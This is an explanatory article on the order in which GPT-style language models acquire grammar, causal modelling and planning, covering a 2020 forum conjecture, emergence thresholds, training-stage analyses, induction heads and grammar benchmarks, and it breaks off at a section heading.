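# The order in which GPT-style language models acquire grammar, causal modelling and planning

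## The 2020 conjecture and the background it needs

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They gain their abilities at different points in training. Early on, a model produces letters in roughly the right proportions. Much later it writes grammatical sentences that mean very little, and later still it can stay on one subject for a page. Small networks also stop improving at a much lower level of ability than large ones. This pattern raises the question of whether the abilities arrive in a regular order, and whether anyone can predict which will come next.

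One early answer came from orthonormal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. His post "Developmental Stages of GPTs", of 26 July 2020, compared three successive OpenAI models to stages in a child's development. The next day he added a guess that models would become good at causal modelling before planning, because planning depends on it. Causal modelling means representing what causes what, well enough to work out what would follow if something changed. Planning, for a system that writes one word at a time, means choosing the current word with a view to later ones. He had very little evidence for this order, but experiments can test it.

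### From text to a trained network

A GPT-style language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The program that splits text into tokens builds its list of them by merging characters that often occur together. GPT-2, the second model in the series, used a list of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

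The network is a transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw on the positions before it. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first GPT, which uses this design. The network looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Twelve layers then rework these lists. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and another operation transforms each position on its own. The network uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

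The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step predictions, where $s_i$ is the token at position $i$:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Next-token training raises this product for text that people have written. The loss, which measures prediction error, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of one quarter, the loss on that word is 2 bits. It would be 1 bit at a probability of one half, and zero at a probability of one.

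Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training can change. In gradient descent, a program calculates for each small batch of text whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the better direction. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used batches of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long, and ran through their collection of books 100 times. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of causes, so if the network comes to represent either, it is because doing so improved its predictions.

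### What the loss rewards first

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) sketched how this procedure could produce an order of acquisition by itself. He measures loss in bits per character. A random guess among all possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare, and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers the loss to about 5, so quickly that an observer could miss it. Learning which words exist, along with plurals and punctuation, lowers it to between 3 and 4, and learning associations between words ("Washington" near "Jefferson") lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Consistent pronouns and the imitation of genres come after that.

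Each step reduces the loss less than the one before. Gwern's example is a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she", or wrongly "he", likes sweet things. Any human reader would notice the error, but guessing between two pronouns adds only one bit of loss. The sentence is a little over 70 characters long, so perfect knowledge of pronouns lowers the loss by about 0.014 bits per character. A contradiction, such as a person who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, adds far less still. Gwern estimates human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and attributes the remaining gap between models and humans to the hardest things to learn. These include knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt and choosing words that build towards an essay's conclusion.

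These figures are illustrations, not measurements. The reasoning is still useful because it ties the order in which a model learns skills to how often each skill helps prediction and how much it helps each time. But it gives no reason to put causality before planning. Gwern leaves both in the same remainder, while orthonormal guesses that causality comes first.

### Checkpoints, scale, probes and interventions

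Researchers can study the order in which language models acquire abilities in two ways. They can test one model's checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, or they can compare finished models of different scale, meaning the size of the network and the amount of data and computation used to train it. In 2020, people outside OpenAI could use only the second method on the GPT series.

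A model's output shows what it does but not how, so researchers use probes and interventions to study its internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in that activity. For example, a researcher can record the activity at the final word of many phrases like "the keys to the cabinet" and train a probe to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new phrases, the activity carries that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher can intervene by altering the activity to resemble the singular case and checking whether the network then continues the phrase with "is" instead of "are".

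Developers may add reinforcement learning after next-token training. The model writes a complete answer, a person or an automatic checker scores it as a whole, and training shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. GPT-3 had no such step. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and listed reinforcement learning among the promising directions for later work. They suspected that pure prediction would run into limits, partly because their training objective gave every token the same weight and partly because a useful assistant has to act towards goals.

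### Three models of nearly one design

OpenAI built the three models in about two years, and changed their size far more than their design.

| | GPT | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | 768 | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Longest text in view, in tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | over 7,000 unpublished books | about 8 million web documents | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

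For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues moved a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in a workable range, and added another at the end. Brown and colleagues kept that design for GPT-3, except that attention in alternate layers reaches only nearby tokens. GPT-3 is also deeper and wider, but this difference in shape probably matters little. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues had found that loss depends strongly on parameters, data and computation, and weakly on shape.

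The difference in training text complicates the comparison more. A model trained on novels and a model trained on web text will differ in subject and voice, whatever their size. So when GPT-3 imitates a style that GPT could not, the training data may be part of the reason.

The models did get better at predicting text. On the Penn Treebank, an old test collection, models are scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is still choosing between. A network of the original GPT's size, which Radford, Wu and colleagues trained on their web documents, scored 66, GPT-2 scored 36 and GPT-3 scored 20.5. On another test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. The same three models got 46, 63 and 76 percent right, though the GPT-2 and GPT-3 teams scored the test slightly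 differently.

GPT-3 could also handle a new case of an unfamiliar task after being given a few worked examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the terms in-context learning and prompting for this. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the behaviour was mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop record, describes the two models as functionally similar and notes that participants found it remarkable that new abilities came merely from a larger network and more text. This gave observers in 2020 some reason to think that models acquire abilities in stages.

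### The sequence, and the exchange with ESRogs

In the models' output, orthonormal saw grammar appear first, then content, then tone. A model that has learned grammar but has no grasp of content writes grammatical sentences that make no sense. The output also became coherent over longer spans, first within phrases, then sentences, then paragraphs. He thought causal inference and planning were plausible next stages if this pattern continued.

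Brown and colleagues' list of GPT-3's weaknesses fits that placement fairly well. They noticed informally that the model had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its longer texts drifted, repeated themselves and sometimes contradicted themselves. But it did well on PIQA, a set of questions about the physical world, so its causal knowledge was patchy rather than absent.

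On 27 July, in an exchange with another LessWrong user, ESRogs, orthonormal conceded that his post had overstated how much planning GPT-3 does. (Whether GPT-3's rhymes required planning became a separate dispute.) He then wrote that planning depends on causal modelling, so he expected causal modelling to get good first.

He had two reasons to expect planning to lag. First, a system needs some idea of what a word will lead to before it can choose that word for the sake of something later. Second, next-token training gives feedback on one word at a time, which may be a poor way to teach anything whose benefit comes much later.

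These reasons differ in scope. If planning does depend on causal modelling, that should hold for any system, regardless of training method, and a model with poor causal modelling could not become a good planner. The feedback problem is specific to next-token training. Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer, so it might ease the problem, and planning could then catch up without any improvement in causal modelling. Late planning is consistent with either reason, so observing it does not show which one is right.

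### How much the evidence could bear

All of this was based on samples of text, without a series of checkpoints, probes or interventions, and people tend to share the samples that impressed them. One of orthonormal's examples of GPT-3's skill was an Emily Dickinson poem that the model had memorised, so he withdrew it.

Memorisation was a known risk with this model. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove their test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. When they searched for overlaps in the Winograd test, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to, they flagged 45 percent of the examples and confirmed that 132 of the items were in the training data. Accuracy on the clean examples was only 2.6 percent lower, so the overlap had little effect on the score. They could check this because they had clean examples for comparison,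 which a reader who admires a single poem does not have.

Gwern defended the use of samples by arguing that the standard tests missed most of what was new in GPT-3, and that nobody would have predicted the quality of its writing from its benchmark scores. This seems like a good reason to read samples, but a weaker reason to rank abilities by them, since the ranking then depends on what readers happen to find striking.

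Comparing only three models also makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump, because the models differ so much in size. GPT-2 is about 13 times the size of GPT, and GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found fairly smooth improvement with size on most tasks. This is evidence against the idea that abilities appear suddenly.

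One GPT-3 result, however, looks more like a change in kind. On LAMBADA, giving the model several solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format before the real question cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percent and raised the largest model's by 10 percent. Taken together, the GPT-3 results support a loose notion of stages for some abilities. They don't show whether it applies to causal modelling or planning, because nobody had measured either one across the eight model sizes.

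He predicted in the post that GPT-4 would probably be able to bring a story to a satisfying end. This is a sensible thing to look for, since a good ending has to fit what came long before it. But it is a loose test of planning, because a model could reach a decent ending by looking back over the story at every step and resolving whatever threads were still open, without having chosen any early sentence to set up the ending. The forecast was still open when orthonormal reviewed his post in December 2021, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

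## What counts as a stage, and how the order is measured

In 2020, orthonormal guessed the order in which abilities appear across successive models, but much of the later evidence is about the order across checkpoints of a single model. The two orders can differ, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Order across scale and order within one run

The order in which skills appear as models get larger might match the order in which they appear during training, because larger size and longer training both lower a model's loss. Suppose each skill appears at a particular loss, say 2.2 for one of them, whatever the model's size. A large model would then reach each skill earlier in training than a small one, but both would acquire the skills in the same order. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes defining emergent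 abilities by loss, as those that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a small case where the orders do match. Its two-layer transformer learned which token tends to follow which before it learned longer patterns. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already found a similar progression among finished models of increasing depth. Models with no attention layers learned which token follows which, and models with one layer learned patterns that skip over the tokens in between.

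The match fails when a model is too small to learn one of the skills. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer models failed the longer sums however wide they were, even though they were perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Because these models never learned the skill, their checkpoints can't show when it develops. The same would be true of planning if it needs more layers than a small model has. The finished model would still be one data point about scale, since it would have causal modelling without planning.

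Small models can also lose skills during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released GPT-style models with many saved checkpoints. In all but the largest size tested, accuracy fell somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and it fell most in the smallest models. Comparing only the finished models would miss any skill that was learned and then lost.

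Checkpoints of one model are a reasonable substitute for a series of models if that model eventually acquires both skills and keeps them. This condition limits the use of checkpoints for studying planning.

### Abrupt changes and gradual gains

The word "stage" also has two meanings. In the weak sense, one skill stays ahead of another while both improve gradually. In the strong sense, a stage begins with an abrupt change in how the network computes. The comparison with child development suggests the strong sense, but orthonormal's conjecture requires only the weak one. It could be right even if causal modelling and planning both improved smoothly, as long as planning stayed behind.

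Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in the strong sense. A network's loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill. At some low points the loss rises steeply in every direction, while at others many parameters can change a little without affecting it. This freedom is called degeneracy.

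They measured it with the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ equals 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm drops out. Take a network with one parameter $w$ and a loss of $w^2$. The settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the interval 100-fold for $w^2$ but only 10-fold for $w^4$. A low $\lambda$ therefore means that many nearby settings work about equally well. A high $\lambda$ means that the network depends on more exact values, which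 is why one can also read it as a measure of complexity.

At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by letting a random search wander close to the current parameters and recording how much the loss rose on average. Wherever $\lambda$ briefly stopped rising or falling, they drew a boundary between stages. Strictly speaking, the theory applies only at a minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. The boundaries therefore need independent support, so the team checked whether the network's behaviour and internal structure changed at the same times. For a language model with 3 million parameters, they mostly did:

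| Training steps | Main change in the network |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It uses the position of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

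An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Captain Orlova" and "Captain" comes up again, the head finds the token that followed "Captain" last time and makes "Orlova" more probable. This takes two layers, because a head in the first layer must record, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head, in the second layer, then searches for a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

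This is good evidence that a network can reorganise in steps, although the steps are less distinct than the table suggests. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before the team could measure any effect on the output. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, $\lambda$ fell, so by this measure the network became simpler while a new mechanism was forming, and nobody has fully explained why. A model can also lose ability during a stage. A second, smaller transformer, trained on a regression task, became worse at handling unusually large inputs during two of its later stages.

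Other training runs produced similar stage boundaries, but Hoogland and colleagues present their results as case studies and do not claim that all transformers develop this way. They expect larger models to change more gradually. None of the stages they identified involves causal modelling or planning, which are probably far beyond a network of this size.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

The loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, but this doesn't rule out stages in the strong sense. If a network learns a thousand skills, each suddenly but at a different step, and each contributes a thousandth of the total drop in average loss, the loss curve will still look smooth.

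Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The task involves carrying. In 256 + 127, the last digits make 13, so the model has to write 3 and add 1 to the next column. The researchers split each change in loss by example and by the direction the parameters had moved, and grouped examples whose resulting loss curves changed at similar times.

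Grouping examples by ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best of those groups, only 51 percent of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in one group from the finer breakdown. About 35 percent of the groups in the finer breakdown also showed a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, while the ordinary loss curves showed no breakthroughs that late.

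The researchers repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and found groups that matched grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker because they chose the final labels partly by hand. The method also takes a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small models. A sudden change along one direction of the parameters may not suddenly change what the model can do. Still, a smooth loss curve is clearly poor evidence that nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

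### Emergence points and thresholds

For the weak sense of stage, researchers need a rule that gives each skill a date. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, define two. Let $a(t)$ be a model's accuracy on a task at checkpoint $t$. With an absolute threshold $\theta$, the emergence point is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds a fixed level:

$$t^*_{\text{abs}}=\min\{t : a(t)>\theta\}$$

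With a relative threshold $\alpha$, it is the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a given fraction of the best accuracy that this model ever achieves on the task:

$$t^*_{\text{rel}}=\min\{t : a(t)\ge \alpha\,\max_s a(s)\}$$

The same definitions work across scale if $t$ stands for the size of the model.

The choice of threshold can reverse the order. Here are invented accuracies for two skills during one training run:

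| Tokens seen (billions) | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 55% | 25% |
| 40 | 68% | 45% |
| 60 | 72% | 85% |
| 80 | 76% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | 92% |

At a threshold of 50 percent, skill A emerges at 20 billion tokens and skill B at 60 billion, so A comes first. At 80 percent, B still emerges at 60 billion but A takes until 100 billion, so B comes first. With a relative threshold of 0.8, A has to reach 65.6 percent and B 73.6 percent, which puts A at 40 billion and B at 60 billion, so A comes first again. The order changes with the threshold, even though the model is the same, because A starts early and improves slowly while B starts late and improves fast. A single emergence point for each skill doesn't show this difference.

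Relative thresholds also let weak models pass on tasks they can barely do. A model whose accuracy peaks at 20 percent passes a relative threshold of 0.5 at 10 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why, across their 91 tasks, different models agree on the order much better under absolute thresholds than under relative ones. Absolute thresholds also seem better for the 2020 conjecture, because "good at planning" presumably means good by some fixed standard. But orthonormal never said how good, and the claim would be hard to score if it held at 50 percent accuracy but failed at 80.

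### The dispute over emergent abilities

Thresholds were also central to a larger argument about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can therefore predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In the typical graph, accuracy stays at the level of guessing up to a certain model size and then climbs steeply.

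In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about 0.1 percent of the time. That rises to 11 percent at 0.8 per token and 60 percent at 0.95. Under this scoring, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a jump.

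When they replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. They also didn't object to all-or-nothing scoring as such. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that their point was about predictability. If an ability counts as emergent because nobody could foresee it, and a different measure makes it foreseeable, then the emergence was a mirage.

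Later work has not fully supported either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* tested checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, including the widely used English set MMLU. It scored the checkpoints by accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which was the probability the model gave the correct choice. All three measures improved suddenly once the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level, so continuous scoring did not remove the jump.

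Zhao and colleagues offered an explanation that draws on both views. They trained hundreds of copies of their addition models, which differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could handle the longer sums and those that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one model per size will therefore often see a sudden breakthrough, even though the chance of success rises gradually.

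To check whether the two clusters came from all-or-nothing scoring, they also replaced accuracy with the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, and the clusters remained. This measure is continuous but quite harsh, since one bad token determines the result. A separate experiment on MMLU is more convincing because they used ordinary log-likelihood and still found two clusters.

Learning the addition task seems to require a minimum model size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Each of the three GPT models that orthonormal compared was a single training run, so if GPT-2 lacked a skill that GPT-3 had, the cause might have been its smaller scale or chance. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

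### Comparing a causal test with a planning test

Raw scores can make causal modelling appear to come before planning, as the conjecture holds, even in a model with no causal knowledge. Suppose the causal test asks which of two events caused the other, and the planning test asks for a correct sequence of ten moves. A model that guesses on the causal test scores 50 percent. If the same model chooses each planning move correctly 90 percent of the time, it completes only about 35 percent of the plans.

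For a fair comparison, the tests should have the same expected score from guessing, require answers of the same length, and use equally familiar words and subjects. Even with matched tests, if solving the planning problem requires the answer to the causal problem plus something more, the planning test can hardly be the easier one, so the test design favours the expected order. It would be better to state the causal facts in the question and vary only how far ahead the model has to look, so that the score depends less on what the model already knows about causes.

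Ordinary benchmarks test several abilities together and cannot separate them. Liu and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. A model's score on it might stall because of weak arithmetic, weak multi-step planning or poor understanding of the text.

A low score can also hide an ability that the model partly has. Zhao and colleagues took a trained model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its final attention layer and its output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 percent exam questions, one cluster of models scored near zero, although guessing among four options gives 25 percent. These models had failed to produce valid answers, so their scores reflect a formatting problem and are almost no evidence of what they had learned about history or law.

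Probes and interventions can find such hidden progress. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on Pythia checkpoints and found that by step 1,000 the network's internal activity already carried much information about grammar, while its performance on a test of grammatical agreement was still low. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied several simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. For each task, they copied attention patterns, which specify how much each position draws on each earlier one, from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the one just before it. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance.

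So the earlier network already had most of the components needed for the task, but lacked the one that finds the relevant tokens. It arguably did not yet have the ability, since it could not do the task without help. But an emergence point based on outputs marks when the last missing component developed. If planning appears late by that measure, it may have started developing late, or one component may have lagged behind the rest.

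### How much the order depends on the seed

A regular order of development should stay the same when the seed changes. PolyPythias tests part of this with fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs were broadly similar. Accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and information about grammar and meaning was close to its final level by step 10,000. The probe scores followed almost the same course at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss spiked and performance dropped.

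Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement stayed near 0.5 for most of training. Two models with the same overall score often got different questions right. PolyPythias tracks broad phases and test scores but does not rank skills by when they appear.

Baherwani and colleagues studied individual skills in models of the same five sizes, also with ten seeds each, and found far more variation. On one repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Among the models that succeeded, the point in training when they first did so varied widely with the seed, although larger models succeeded earlier on average. Some of this variation may come from testing each task with a single prompt,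 but they report that the findings also hold with more prompts.

These results are compatible because the broad course of training is stable even though the timing of a particular skill varies. Two skills that appear at similar times on average may well swap places from one run to the next. In an extreme case from the same study, a transformer was trained on an artificial task with sixteen rules, each of which computed one output digit from three input digits. The rules were of the same kind and roughly equally difficult, and models trained from different seeds learned them in different orders. A fixed order between causal modelling and planning would therefore need a cause, such as a large difference in difficulty, a difference in how often each one helps prediction, or a real dependence of planning on causal modelling. Detecting a fixed order would take several runs, because one of the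 two has to come first in any single run.

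## Grammar, meaning and coherence over longer text

In 2020, orthonormal observed that grammar, then content, then tone appeared in the output of successive GPT models. Testing this order requires narrower definitions. A model has grammar if it gives well-formed sentences a higher probability than ill-formed ones. It handles meaning if it infers what a sentence implies. Its writing is coherent if people, topic and plot stay consistent from one sentence to the next.

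A model can write grammatical sentences without getting the meaning right or staying coherent over longer text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) gave small models the openings of children's stories to complete. In one, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the model has to fill in what Lily asks for "instead". A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that she asked her mother for a dog, which is grammatical but ignores what "instead" implies. A larger model had her ask her father for a cat. In another opening, a girl called Jane asks Alice and Jack for their names, and a single-layer model had Jack reply that he was Jane. His reply is grammatical and its meaning is clear, but it contradicts the story.

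### From word counts to word sequences

Early in training, a model's predictions mostly follow simple word statistics. An n-gram is a run of *n* words. A unigram model predicts each word from its overall frequency, a bigram model also uses the word before it, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. After "she poured the milk into the", a unigram model would predict "the", a bigram model might predict "same", and a 5-gram model could predict "glass".

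*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Most were transformers with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The rest were small Mamba and RWKV models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Some models were trained on a mixed collection called The Pile and others on web pages. The study recorded the probability each model gave to about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen. Early in training, these probabilities correlated most strongly with unigram probabilities, then with those of bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. The order was the same for every design, dataset and size.

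Frequent words also tend to appear in frequent sequences, so the team used a regression to separate the influences. At each checkpoint they fitted

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w\mid c)\approx\beta_0+\beta_1\log p_1(w)+\beta_5\log p_5(w\mid c)+\beta_s\,\text{sim}(w,c)$$

where $w$ is the word, $c$ is the text before it, and $p_1$ and $p_5$ are its unigram and 5-gram probabilities. The last term measures how similar the word's meaning is to that of its context, using lists of numbers that a separate program had learned for each word.

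The coefficients changed in three phases. First, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_s$ rose while $\beta_5$ stayed at or slightly below zero. Next, $\beta_1$ fell and $\beta_5$ rose sharply. Finally, all of them began to settle. When word frequency had its greatest influence, the formula explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions. The fit then worsened, most in the largest models, but after the first steps of training the formula always explained at least half of the variation.

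The early order seems to come more from the prediction task than from the transformer design. When Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or above from step 80 onwards. But the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so they provide little evidence about later training. The timing also varied, with larger Pythia models entering the phases earlier than smaller ones and the larger GPT-2 model entering them later than the smaller one.

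A model needs more than good word statistics to follow grammar. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", the four words before the verb, "the old wooden cabinet", favour "is", so the model has to connect the verb to "keys" to choose "are". *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) describes a similar progression. Models at first resemble a bag of words, which records nearby words without their order. They then resemble n-gram models, and over time they seem to respond more to sentence structure.

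### Induction heads

Statistics from the training text can't help much with a name that appears only in the current story. For this, a model can use induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies how these heads form and uses the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* as one example. The tokenizer splits "The Dursleys" into four tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". At the first mention, an earlier layer records at "leys" that "urs" came just before it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head finds that record and makes "leys" more probable.

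The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and raised that token's probability.

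Induction heads formed suddenly. To gauge how well a model used extra context, the researchers measured how much lower its loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.22 bits up to about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it was nearly 0.6 bits, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Models with only one layer, which cannot form the two-step mechanism behind these heads, showed neither the heads nor the bump.

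For small models, there is good evidence that the heads caused the improvement. Disabling them greatly reduced the benefit of extra context, and altering the attention operation so that a single layer could do both steps shifted the improvement to match. The evidence for large models is weaker. It is mostly correlational and comes from about 15 checkpoints per model, so another mechanism that forms at the same time might be partly responsible.

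Later work supports the link between the sudden change and the circuit, at least in a controlled setting. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), small transformers learned to reuse labels given earlier in their input, and the loss dropped suddenly just as the induction circuit formed. The network had replaced a simpler method with a better one. Heads in the first layer contributed directly to the answers earlier in training, but by the end, cutting their direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

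Induction heads help with coherence because they keep names consistent, but they do it by copying. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the change made the model worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, so the model predicted it again.

### How grammar develops

*BLiMP* (2019) provides the usual test of grammar. It consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences with only one well formed, such as "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model passes a pair if it gives the well-formed sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The test is suitable for early checkpoints because the model doesn't have to write anything or follow an instruction. BLiMP covers 67 contrasts, grouped into 12 broader phenomena.

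A model can pass some of these pairs by remembering phrases. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contained the contrast and the context needed to judge it, then checked whether that phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. On five BLiMP contrasts, their main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80 percent accuracy on familiar phrases earlier than on unfamiliar ones. The delay was fairly short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles.

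Muckatira and colleagues selected contrasts that the models learned at a convenient speed and dropped a sixth contrast that showed no delay. Grammar can therefore begin as memory for phrases, though it may not always, so a high early score doesn't establish that a model has learned a general rule.

Models also acquire grammar gradually and unevenly. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one model scored 97.5 percent on matching words like "herself" to the right noun, but only 68.8 percent on islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of, and 64.5 percent on words like "ever" that usually need a negative context. Progress was also uneven over time in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024). Models barely improved on most phenomena during the first 100 million tokens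 and then improved sharply. On several phenomena, their accuracy fell before it rose.

Even very large models fail to learn some grammar. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. It scored 84 percent on BLiMP overall but only 50 percent on one contrast involving reflexives that come before the noun they refer to, as in "It is herself that Anna blames". A small GPT-2 model improved on this contrast early in training and then got worse.

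The main reason seems to be that such sentences are rare. Renduchintala and Bhatia took the nine contrasts on which a model with 124 million parameters did worst. For each one, they trained a new copy of the model after replacing 1 percent of the training data with generated text that contained about 3,000 sentences of the relevant type. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine, and on the reflexive contrast it rose from 37 to 79 percent. As few as 30 examples raised it to 72 percent. Accuracy on the ninth contrast stayed near chance whatever they added. A construction can be learned late because it is rare in the training data, even if the rule is easy to learn.

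These are exceptions in a test that models mostly do well on. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that the best transformers match or beat humans in 7 of 11 BLiMP categories. But because of the exceptions, the claim that grammar comes first can apply only to common constructions.

### Form before meaning

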